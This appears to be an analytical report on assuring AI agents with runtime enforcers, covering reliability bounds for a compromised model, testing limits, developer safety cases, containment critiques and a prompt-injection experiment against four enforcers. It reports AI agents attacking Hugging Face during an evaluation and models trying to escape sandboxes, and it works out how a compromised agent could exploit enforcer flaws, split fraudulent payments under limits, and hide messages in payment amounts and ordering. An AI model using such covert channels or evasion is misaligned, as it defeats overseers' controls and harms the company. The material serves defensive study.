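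Suppose they are 90% confident that a careful team built both channels, in which case pfd_A is 1/10,000 and pnp_B is 1/1,000. If the team was careless, the figures are 1/100 and 1/10. The averages are about 1/1,000 and 1/100, as in the earlier example, and multiplying the unrounded averages gives about 1/84,000. The average of the product is about 1/10,000, more than eight times higher, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a careless team.

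Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links arise only from causes common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor. They propose that assessors put all of these worries into one number, C, and assume that if a common cause is present the system is certain to fail. The bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' average estimates of the two parameters when no common cause is present. With C at 1/100,000 and the earlier figures for the channels, the bound is about 2/100,000, so half of the remaining risk comes from the common causes. If the team improved both channels to 1/10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the bound at about 1/100,000. Littlewood and Rushby chose this value for C partly because British nuclear assessors accept no lower figure for common-cause faults.

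Other methods need no single figure for common causes. Littlewood and Rushby report that Littlewood and Povyakalo "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pfd_A is below 1/10,000, and 90% confident that pnp_B is too, can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement that channel B be perfect. They consider a "quasi-perfect" channel B, whose failure probability is small enough to make no practical difference.

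An assessor still needs grounds for a particular value of pnp_B. Relevant evidence includes a formal specification that captures the critical properties, a proof that the program satisfies it, and tests without failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1/100 and 1/10,000 credible for a channel with strong evidence of this kind. They concede that nobody has experience estimating such probabilities, so their example uses the most cautious end of the range. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* develops a way to use the operating record of earlier, similar systems. Enforcers for AI agents have a short record, so this method would help little at present.

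On this view, a proof lowers pnp_B but not to zero, because the specification or the proof tools may be wrong. One of Moon and Varshney's four runs verified a safety condition that the program satisfied only vacuously. Four runs are far too few to estimate an error rate, but a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw does not seem too pessimistic for a new enforcer with a machine-written specification.

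It also matters which property the enforcer checks. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer in charge kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check properties from the system's safety case, such as the distribution of fuel between tanks, because the detailed requirements for components often contain the mistake. For the invoice agent, this means checking the money that leaves the account instead of whether the agent followed the prescribed steps for processing a bill.

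### The bound for a compromised model

Both channels at Sizewell B monitor the reactor, whereas the enforcer monitors the invoice agent, which does the company's work. Littlewood and Rushby call this second arrangement a monitored architecture. They derive a bound of the same form for it, using A's rate of failure over time instead of its probability of failure on a demand. To simplify the comparison, this section counts each invoice as one demand. The agent fails if it requests a payment that the policy forbids, and the system fails if that payment goes through.

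Littlewood and Rushby assume that A fails by accident. This report extends their argument to a compromised model, which requests forbidden payments on purpose. In that case pfd_A becomes 1 and the bound rises from 1/100,000 to 1/100, so only the quality of the enforcer limits the risk.

In this case the derivation no longer needs the independence step, because the probability that A fails and B is imperfect can never exceed the probability that B is imperfect, however the two are related. The assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does also becomes more realistic. It greatly overstates the risk from accidental errors, which would seldom coincide with a rare flaw in the enforcer, but a capable adversary looks for the flaw and tries to exploit it.

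A bound of 1/100 means that there is at most a 1% chance that the enforcer has a flaw the model can exploit. It does not mean that one in every hundred forbidden payments gets through. The model can make a million attempts without success if there is no flaw, but if there is one, the model may find it and use it every day until somebody notices.

An honest model's advantage also shrinks over a long deployment. If it errs independently on each invoice, the probability of at least one forbidden payment in N invoices is at most

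pnp_B × (1 − (1 − pfd_A)^N).

With the figures above, this bound reaches 0.95% after 3,000 invoices, almost the same as the 1% for a compromised model. The real difference in risk is probably larger than the difference between these bounds, since an honest model would encounter the enforcer's flaw only by chance.

Littlewood and Rushby define risk as the probability or rate of a failure multiplied by the severity of its worst consequences. If the invoice account holds €2 million, a 1% chance of losing it all amounts to an expected loss of €20,000, excluding in-policy harm. The company could halve this expected loss by keeping half as much in the account, or by gathering enough evidence to halve its estimate of pnp_B.

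The two-channel theorem does not justify claiming a bound of 1/10,000 after adding a second enforcer that also has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. Its independence step relies on the contrast between an event on one demand and a lasting property of a program, but the imperfections of two enforcers are both lasting properties. The same misreading of the payment policy could produce both. A second enforcer may still help a great deal, but the company would need evidence that the two are unlikely to share a flaw and that the model cannot influence both.

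### What random tests can establish

Tests can provide part of the evidence about an enforcer. If it gives the wrong answer on a fraction p of requests, the probability that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000 and n = 3,000,

(0.999)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497.

An enforcer that fails on at least 1 request in 1,000 would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time. Passing all 3,000 therefore supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

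As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free tests needed to rule out a given failure rate is about three divided by that rate. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests, and Littlewood and Rushby put the practical limit of random testing at about this level. For the most critical functions of an aircraft, regulators want less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting that by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

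The calculation is valid only if the tests have the same distribution as real requests, and if the testers can reliably tell whether each answer was right. A compromised model breaks the first condition because it chooses the requests. Suppose the enforcer has a timing flaw, so that when two requests arrive within the same millisecond, it checks both against the day's total before adding either. Together they can exceed the €50,000 limit. An honest agent that handles one invoice at a time might never send such a pair, so 3,000 tests based on its behaviour might not include one, even though a compromised model could send such pairs repeatedly.

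Test designers can look for such flaws deliberately. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer for financial transfers that issues single-use permissions. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one permission produced exactly one success. The program also gave the specified result in 34 fixed test cases and 15 further checks. Even if the 100 trials had been random samples of real use, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3%. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, say their results show that the specified rules can run as a program. They do not claim that the program is ready for production or secure in deployment.

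Developers face the same problem when they test whole systems. In July 2026, after pausing internal deployment of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI wrote that an evaluation is most useful when it reflects the tasks and run lengths of real deployment. It turned failures it had observed into adversarial tests, and found that better results on these led to safer behaviour in production. This is good evidence about the kinds of failure OpenAI had already seen, but a model trying to get around its restrictions might do something the tests don't cover.

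### How standards and official guidance count enforcement

Functional safety standards, which cover equipment that must act correctly to prevent accidents, credit a protective function with a stated reduction in risk. The basic international standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels. For a protective function that is rarely called on, level 1 requires a failure probability below 1/10 per demand and level 4 requires one below 1/10,000. A bound of 1/100 separates levels 1 and 2. These levels concern failures on demands that arise from the equipment's use, so a company could not simply apply them to an enforcer whose demands come from an adversary.

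Aviation guidelines give credit for a monitor differently. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a system can reach level A, the highest level of assurance, with a main channel that meets only level C, if a level A monitor watches it. An AI agent behind a carefully built enforcer looks similar, but level C still requires evidence about the main channel. An analyst who assumes that the model is compromised can give it no credit, so the enforcer has to meet the whole requirement alone.

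ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) extends functional safety to AI. Among other arrangements, it covers a conventional safety function that protects equipment controlled by AI. ISO 42001, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists among the standards that inform its approach, instead concerns how an organisation manages its AI work. Compliance with it would give an assessor little help in choosing a value for pnp_B.

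A report on AI published by Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), also recommends that engineers consider the entire system before they analyse the hazards of the AI component. It notes that testing has limits when the component is a black box with an incomplete specification. It warns that human operators may have to diagnose an AI's faults as they emerge, so a design that relies on operators as a layer of protection needs evidence that they can do this.

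### Safety cases at AI developers

Dependability engineers bring such evidence together in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as an assurance argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar definition that also covers training. That addition matters because a model can act on the world before deployment, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

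OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

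The proposed guidelines combine enforcement with other safeguards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them as covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would strengthen the sandboxes and the infrastructure around them, and use versions of the model in training to search for gaps. They would also keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter, and run a live monitor that can automatically pause training. The guidelines do not cover models deployed internally or to customers.

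OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a layered system that also covers deployment. OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and confines them with restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and a network perimeter that cuts off the whole cluster. Teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

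These attacks imitate a compromised model better than random tests would, but they yield no failure rate, since nobody knows how the attempts compare with those a future model will make. It is also unclear what to conclude when an attack succeeds. Littlewood and Rushby hold that if a fault appears during the final assessment of a supposedly perfect channel, the claim of perfection fails and the engineers must replace the whole channel. In its September guidelines, OpenAI instead asks developers to find gaps and close them. That is sensible for infrastructure in constant use, but each gap found should raise an assessor's estimate of how many others remain.

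At each stage of development, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. To make the kind of argument Littlewood and Rushby describe, OpenAI would also need to estimate the chance that each protection has an exploitable flaw and the chance that several share the same one. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gains broader access in deployment.

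## The view that evidence about the model is still needed

Some critics accept that an enforcer can maintain its invariant whatever the model does, but object that the invariant covers too little. They argue that nobody can write rules about actions that cover the most serious harms from AI, so an assurance argument also needs evidence about the model.

### Harm that depends on meaning

Suppose the invoice agent also writes a weekly report for the finance director. An enforcer can check that the report goes only to her and that the agent sends no more than one a week. But if the report falsely says that a failing supplier has delivered everything on time, she may sign a new contract with that supplier, and the company would lose money because of a message the policy allowed.

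In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) gives misinformation as an example of a harm that would be hard to write a rule against. Someone who receives a chatbot's answer might post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so whoever writes the rule cannot know whose beliefs to consider. Misinformation is also hard to define, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people when it is presented out of context.

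A similar problem arises between computers, even though engineers can describe software exactly. A commenter on Dickson's essay imagines a program that exchanges ordinary messages with database servers on the internet. Some sequence of these messages, each harmless on its own, might trigger an undiscovered bug in one of the servers. To prove that the program never does this, its developers would have to describe every system it might contact, including flaws that nobody has found. They could much more easily prove that outsiders cannot make the program misbehave, because they have its code.

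People who design enforcers largely accept this limit. David and colleagues note that a benign model and a malicious one can produce the same observable events, so an enforcer cannot apply a rule against malice. They suggest adding a layer that inspects message content and classifies intent, but an attacker may be able to evade that layer, so their theorem does not rely on it.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules has fundamental as well as practical limits. Young reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This difficulty affects systems that have to verify meaning, but not a system that only looks up a payee on a list.

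### Proofs about a world that resists modelling

Dickson mainly criticises the guaranteed-safe AI programme, arguing that proofs apply only to systems of symbols. For example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the program was free of certain internal faults, but not that the landing would succeed or that the transistors would keep working. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

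Biology is harder to model than a landing. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesisers that would not run without a proof of safety. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data, and Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

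A reader of the essay objected that this attacks a proposal nobody had made. The advocates' examples include a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires no simulation of the human body. The reader is right that this is a much easier goal. A synthesiser could compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences, and engineers could prove that it never makes a listed one. But this enforced invariant on the machine's output would not protect against a dangerous virus that is not on the list, and a capable AI might be able to design one.

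Omohundro also replied to Dickson that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, and that engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable. Another commenter responded that nobody can use quantum field theory to derive even how water freezes under pressure. Engineers instead rely on measurements and on approximations suited to each problem. The commenter's point seems more important for safety proofs, because a law of nature is of little use to a verifier that cannot compute its consequences.

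Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, as it since has, but less with models and specifications. He reasoned that an AI at the level of a human expert would merely add to the millions of hours experts have already spent on these problems. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that modelling biology in this way would take about a thousand years of progress. The speaker welcomes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

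These objections are much weaker against an enforcer with a narrow policy, because it needs no world model. But Dickson's last objection still applies. A customer who receives a proof about a machine or an internet service has to establish that the proof describes the system in use, which Dickson thinks would require intensive and continuous physical inspection.

### Whether one layer has enough information

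Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of checks can establish that an agent is safe. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms in a care home, check on the residents and not disturb anyone during rest periods. Three things then have to be true:

- The robot's plan matches what the caregiver wants and complies with the home's policies.
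- The state of the building permits the plan. One of the rooms might be closed for a clinical procedure.
- The robot's movements are physically safe, even if a resident steps into its path.

The information needed to check these becomes available at different times. Two runs can have the same instructions and the same plan, but with the room open in one and closed in the other. A checker that has only the plan must return the same result for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Checking the building at the start is not enough either, because a resident may step into the corridor during the run. Some checks cannot wait until the robot is moving, because it may do something irreversible before anyone has established that its plan was authorised.

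Bensalem and colleagues conclude that an agent needs at least three separately certified stages. They concede that one component could run all the checks in sequence, but they would count this as three layers with hidden boundaries. Their argument is therefore about when a system checks each condition, and an enforcer with access to current data could carry out all three stages. The invoice agent's enforcer already looks up the latest payee list and total when it receives a request, but it cannot check whether the manager wanted this invoice paid.

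The arithmetic of the three layers shows why that matters. Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the guarantees about the plan, the surroundings and the movements hold. Then

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2.

Suppose engineers make the guarantees about surroundings and movements certain, so p_O = p_F = 1. The probability that the system is safe is then p_U. If the plan is acceptable 95% of the time, no improvement to the other layers can raise the probability of safety above 95%.

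Either protection system at Sizewell B can shut down the reactor, so the danger is that both fail together. Here, each of the three layers prevents a different kind of harm, so all three must work. For given failure rates, failures spoil fewer runs when they coincide than when they occur separately.

Bensalem and colleagues also cite Agent-SafetyBench, a 2024 benchmark on which agents scored 68.4% for safe content but only 30.4% for safe behaviour. They accept that this gap may have several causes, and the agents tested are now old. Their case relies on the argument about information, which does not depend on how capable the agents are.

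### The argument from the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, make the broader claim that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence, by which they mean a machine that can run any program and act on the world according to the result. Their proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve this problem correctly in every case.

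On their definition, a machine is containable if some control procedure prevents it from acting when its program would harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. The procedure relies on a function Harm(R, D), which returns "true" if running program R on input D would harm humans and "false" if it would not. To show that this function cannot exist, they suppose that it does and reason as follows:

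1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation from the world and then performs an action that harms humans.
3. If T halts on I, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful action. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches it.
4. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is therefore "true" exactly when T halts on I.

The function would thus solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Since a superintelligence could run HaltHarm with any T and I, Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem either.

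*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, replies that the theorem is about arbitrary programs. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers can verify a particular program, and they could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Omohundro gives much the same answer. It is correct, but it offers little reassurance about current agents, which contain neural networks that nobody designed for verification and routinely write and run new code.

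An enforcer avoids the problem in a different way, because it does not predict what a program will do. Suppose the invoice agent writes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If the program finds one, it requests a payment to an unlisted payee. An auditor would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, unsolved since 1742, to predict whether the program will ever make that request. The enforcer can wait, because no payment is requested unless the search succeeds, and if a request does come, the enforcer looks up the payee and refuses.

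The same applies to HaltHarm. The enforcer never needs to determine whether T halts if it can recognise and refuse the harmful action when the program proposes it. Under David and colleagues' contracts, an enforcer can always decide whether to allow a proposed action.

The theorem also concerns control procedures that stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one, which is more than safety requires. A procedure that stops everything is easy to compute and prevents all the harm in question, though it makes the machine useless. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that in practice people will have to accept a small rate of error in judging whether a machine is harmful. But the theorem does not imply that any of those errors must be dangerous, since a cautious controller can err only by refusing harmless actions.

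The theorem makes containment look too easy in one respect, because its harmful action is a single explicit operation that a policy could forbid by name. Real harm may come from a misleading report or an undiscovered virus, and an enforcer cannot watch for an action that its rules do not describe. The difficulty of writing the policy is therefore a better reason for scepticism than the halting problem.

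### Certifying tools in advance

Undecidability becomes a problem again if an organisation wants to know beforehand what software will attempt. Agents can acquire new tools while they work. For example, the invoice agent might download a program to read an unusual file format, and the company might want a certificate that the program will never attempt anything the contract forbids.

David and colleagues call a tool "forbid-free" if there is no input on which it would attempt a forbidden event. They show how to build a tool that defeats any general test for this property. Take a program M and an input x. The tool ignores whatever input it receives, simulates M on x and attempts a forbidden event only if M halts. Then

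the tool is forbid-free ⟺ M does not halt on x.

A general test would therefore solve the halting problem. The result applies whenever the tools' programming language can simulate any program and the contract forbids at least one kind of event. Lean checked the final step, that undecidability follows if such a construction exists, but not the construction itself.

An organisation can still use a cautious test that passes only tools it can show to be safe, but any such test will also reject some harmless tools. Even a forbid-free tool might break the contract in other ways, for example by exceeding its budget.

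The company can usually avoid needing a certificate by running the file reader in a sandbox that sends every attempted effect to the enforcer, which refuses forbidden events as they arise. David and colleagues make this a condition of their guarantee for any tool the agent acquires. If the company gives the file reader direct access to the bank, the file reader becomes part of the trusted base. The company then needs to know in advance how the file reader will behave, which no general test can determine.

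### What evidence the critics want

Bensalem and colleagues consider the missing evidence statistical. They want engineers to estimate each layer's probability of success from records of the agent at work, and to repeat the estimates whenever someone updates or replaces the model. They acknowledge standard statistical methods do not fit these records, because each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. A single fault may also affect several layers if they rely on the same language model. Until researchers solve these problems, Bensalem and colleagues regard their bounds as targets for certification rather than usable certificates.

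A proof about the model itself would be much stronger evidence. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes an automated method that studied a neural network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example, and nothing comparable exists for a large language model.

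Another, broader reason to want evidence about the model is that an enforcer protects only the systems behind it. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, one commenter suggested that an AI seeking power could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His long-term answer would require every AI to operate on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before then the most dangerous. If the model has no tendency to seek power, that protection applies wherever the model runs.

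Defenders of enforcers reply that evidence about a model is weakest when the model is compromised, which is when the company most needs it. Suppose a backdoor in the invoice agent responds to one invoice in a million. A random sample of 3,000 invoices has about a 0.3% chance of including one that triggers it, so the sample will almost certainly not reveal the backdoor. But the attacker can send the trigger whenever they choose. Deliberate tests may not help either if the model can distinguish them from real invoices.

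This is a good reason not to let evidence about the model replace a limit on payments. It does not help with the weekly report, which the payment limit does not protect. For the report, the company can either rely on what it knows about the model or give the finance director another source of information, such as warehouse records that the agent cannot edit.

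## Can the harm be written as a rule about observable actions?

An enforcer can cap payments at €50,000 a day, but it cannot determine whether a weekly report is misleading. Many harms fall between these two cases. Whether an enforcer can prevent them depends on how the policy describes them and what information the enforcer receives.

### Violations that show in a finite history

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies an enforcer can uphold if it monitors a program and halts it before any step that would break the policy. Such an enforcer has a record of the steps so far. It has no information about what the program would do next, or what it would have done with different inputs. Any policy it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

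1. The policy judges each run of the program by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can put it right. The program might stop before it takes that step, so the enforcer cannot count on it.
3. Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets these conditions a safety property. The daily payment limit is a safety property because once a payment takes the total above €50,000, the finite history up to that point breaks the rule, whatever happens afterwards. "Pay every valid invoice eventually" is not a safety property, because the agent could always still pay an outstanding invoice later.

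Some safety properties are unenforceable too. If the company adds a 30-day deadline to the rule about valid invoices, a violation is detectable on day 31, but an enforcer that can only block actions cannot prevent it. Schneider makes a similar point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. An enforcer cannot uphold this rule by halting the program, because time keeps passing. Halting would work if the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds.

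A rule that the agent's payments must reveal nothing about staff salaries fails the first condition. Whether a payment of €4,812.50 reveals anything depends on what the agent would have paid if the salaries had been different, and no record of a single run contains that. Security researchers call this kind of rule an information flow policy, and Schneider concludes that monitoring cannot enforce such policies exactly.

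The company can often enforce a stricter rule instead. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The enforcer needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks every message in the second state. This prevents messages from leaking the file's contents, but it also stops harmless ones. The rule "never pay for goods that do not arrive" is unenforceable if payment comes first, because the goods may still be on their way. "Pay only for goods that the warehouse has recorded as received" is enforceable, though the company could no longer buy from suppliers who want payment in advance.

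Schneider's enforcer can only halt a program. Later researchers studied monitors that can also edit a run by dropping, inserting or delaying individual actions. David and colleagues note that such monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Suppose every payment needs an entry in the company's ledger, and the agent normally writes the entry just after it pays. The payment breaks the rule and the entry then repairs the violation, so the rule fails the second condition. An editing monitor can hold the payment until the entry arrives and then release both. This works only if the payment can wait and the agent does not need the bank's confirmation to write the entry. Editing does not help with the salary rule, because the monitor still has only one run to examine.

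### Situations that look the same to the enforcer

A policy can be a safety property and still depend on facts the enforcer does not have. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and prepares to mark it as ready, which it should do only if the draft has not changed since the check. If Oma has just edited the draft and no service has recorded the edit, an enforcer that relies on the existing records receives the same information as if she had not edited it. The enforcer must allow the request in both cases or refuse it in both, and a more sophisticated check of the same records would not help.

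The general result concerns a set R of situations that might hold when the agent proposes an action. Let obs(w) be the information that the enforcer receives in situation w, and let A(w) mean that the action is acceptable there. The best guard is

accept observation o ⟺ A(w) holds for every w in R with obs(w) = o.

Alglave and Cousot prove that this guard never accepts an unacceptable action, and that no other guard with this property accepts more. This guard makes the right decision in every case exactly when no two situations in R give the same observation but need opposite decisions.

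Suppose the invoice agent requests €8,000 for a listed supplier, and the company wants to pay only if the goods have arrived. Four situations are possible:

| What happened | Warehouse record | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| The goods arrived and a clerk recorded them | Received | Pay |
| The goods arrived but nobody has recorded them yet | None | Pay |
| The goods never arrived | None | Refuse |
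| The goods never arrived but a clerk recorded them anyway | Received | Refuse |

If the enforcer receives only the payee and the amount, all four cases look the same, so it must either refuse every such invoice or sometimes pay for goods that were not delivered. Access to the warehouse records does not solve the problem by itself, because a record may be present or absent both when the company should pay and when it should not. If the company assumes that its clerks never invent deliveries, they become part of the trusted base and the last row is ruled out. The enforcer can then safely pay whenever there is a record, but payment for unrecorded deliveries has to wait.

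The guarantee therefore depends on the list of situations. Alglave and Cousot show that adding situations can only make the best guard refuse more, so listing too many makes the guard less convenient but no less safe. If the company leaves out a situation that can occur, the guarantee may fail. Alglave and Cousot also show that a guard's reason for refusing is reliable only if it holds in every situation that matches the observation. "There is no delivery record" would be a reliable reason for refusing an invoice, but "the goods did not arrive" might be false.

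### Enforcers that have to perceive their surroundings

The observation limit is particularly severe when the enforcer needs machine learning to find out what is happening, such as where other vehicles are. Suppose a guard meant to keep a car from hitting anything relies on an image classifier that sometimes reports a clear road when a pedestrian is present. The guard can't tell these false reports from correct ones, so it could avoid every dangerous mistake only by keeping the car parked.

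Engineers instead accept a small rate of error, so the claim no longer covers every sequence of actions. It becomes a probability, estimated from scenes similar to those in which they tested the classifier. Nobody can write an exact rule for identifying pedestrians from pixels, even though the camera image may contain enough information for a person to see the pedestrian at once. Engineers therefore use a learned rule, which belongs in the trusted base and raises the same inspection problems as the original model.

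Perception errors matter more when an adversary can keep trying. Suppose the invoice enforcer used a vision model to check photographs of signed delivery notes, and each forgery had an independent 1% chance of being accepted. A fraudster who submitted 100 forgeries would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. Designers can often remove the need for perception by changing how the enforcer receives its information. Here, the company could have the warehouse send a digitally signed message for each delivery, which the enforcer can check exactly.

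### What a compromised agent can take within the rules

A policy that is enforceable and fully observable can still permit a lot of harm. Suppose a fraudster takes over a listed supplier's invoicing, and the invoice agent is compromised. The agent requests five payments of €10,000 for goods that do not exist. Each goes to a listed payee, none exceeds the limit for a single payment, and together they total exactly €50,000. The enforcer correctly allows them all. If the agent does this every day and the accounts department discovers the fraud after five days, the company has lost €250,000.

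In general, the loss is at most B × d, where B is the daily limit and d is the number of days before someone stops the payments. This guarantee is still valuable because the agent cannot empty a €2 million account overnight. The company can also reduce the maximum loss by shortening d. If the accounts department checked payments against deliveries every evening, the same daily limit would cap the loss at €50,000. Adding a limit of €10,000 per payee per day would cap the loss through any one supplier at €50,000 over five days, without reducing the total the company can pay to all its suppliers.

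A rule that allows payment only when warehouse records show delivery would address this fraud more directly. The agent could then pay for missing goods only if someone had falsely recorded their delivery. Each rule like this moves part of the risk from the model to people or records that the company may understand better.

### Information hidden in permitted actions

A permitted payment can carry out information as well as money. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass on the information it receives. He distinguished leaks through storage that another program can read, through legitimate outputs such as the bill for a service, and through covert channels, which are not intended for transferring information at all, such as a program's effect on the speed of a shared computer. The term "covert channel" now often also covers messages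 hidden in features of permitted actions that were not meant to carry them.

A payment's amount can carry such a message. If the invoice agent may choose any amount from €0.01 to €10,000.00, it has a million options, and

log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9.

Each payment can therefore carry about 20 bits to a payee who knows the code. Thirteen payments would be enough to send a 256-bit encryption key. If the amounts are spread evenly over the range, they average about €5,000, so the daily limit allows about ten payments, or 200 bits.

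Smaller payments can carry much more information, because the policy does not limit how many the agent makes. As the agent spends the €50,000, it can decide after each cent whether to start a new payment. Each decision carries one bit, so the limit allows up to 5 million bits a day, or 625 kilobytes. This would take about 2.5 million payments, which a bank would presumably notice, but the enforcer would allow them. The company should limit the number of payments as well as their total.

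The company can remove the agent's choice of amount by having the enforcer pay only the exact sums on recorded invoices, provided that the agent cannot write those records. This is a stricter rule of the kind Schneider describes, since it restricts a flow of information without having to detect one. The agent can still choose the order of payments. Ten invoices can be paid in 3,628,800 orders, which lets the agent encode nearly 22 bits. The company can remove this choice too by having the enforcer pay all approved invoices in a fixed order at a fixed time. The agent could then choose only which invoices to submit.

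Agents that use the internet have far more freedom. In David and colleagues' example, the agent may send 10,000 requests to a client's website and can choose between two types of request each time. If an attacker controls the website, the agent can send it 10,000 bits through these choices alone, enough for 39 encryption keys. The contract's description of a request also omits the path (the part of the web address after the site's name), so the agent could write much longer messages there. David and colleagues' guarantee does not cover hidden messages or signals in the timing of actions. They suggest an extended contract could include rules about timing, but preventing leaks through content would require an enforcer that inspects the content.

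### An experiment with four enforcers

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested how much harm gets past enforcers of different strictness in a simulated workplace with 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five of the tools read material such as emails, web pages and files, through which an attacker's instructions can reach the agent. The other seven do things such as send emails, delete files, run commands and adjust industrial equipment. An attack succeeds if a separate program, which plays no part in the defences, judges that any action went beyond what the user's request authorised.

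The weakest of the four enforcers checks only whether the task may use a given tool. The next also checks the arguments, such as the recipient of an email, but so naively that an attacker can get past it, for example by adding a second recipient or by writing a web address that begins with a trusted name but leads elsewhere. The third has checks that resist many of these tricks. The strictest allows only the specific actions the task needs and restricts where confidential data can go.

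Aljumaily and colleagues ran 33 working variants of their attacks against each enforcer's code. They also used two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, as agents in 156 attack episodes per enforcer. Finally, they simulated a compromised model that obeys every injected instruction and tries every attack in every variant.

| Enforcer | Attack variants admitted, out of 33 | Attacks carried out, 1.5B model | Attacks carried out, 7B model | Success of simulated compromised model | Severe actions by simulated compromised model |
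|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools only | 27 | 42% | 67% | 92% | 62% |
| Naive argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% | 92% | 62% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% | 62% | 8% |
| Task-specific permissions | 1 | 1% | 8% | 23% | 0% |

With no defence, the two real models carried out 66% and 86% of the attacks. Behind the strictest enforcer, they still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the attack succeeded only 2 and 12 times out of 156 each. All 14 successes were in one task, where the agent reports the pressure in a system and the attacker wants the report to be false. The enforcer allowed this attack, so its success depended on the model. The larger model apparently wrote the false report in all 12 of the task's attack episodes, and the other model did so in 2.

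The naive and hardened checks performed almost equally well against the real models, because the attacks in those runs did not vary how they disguised their arguments. In a simulation where the attacker had 25 attempts and could vary them, 85% of attacks got past the naive checks and 31% past the hardened ones. A company that tested its enforcer only with fixed attacks might conclude that hardening was a waste of effort.

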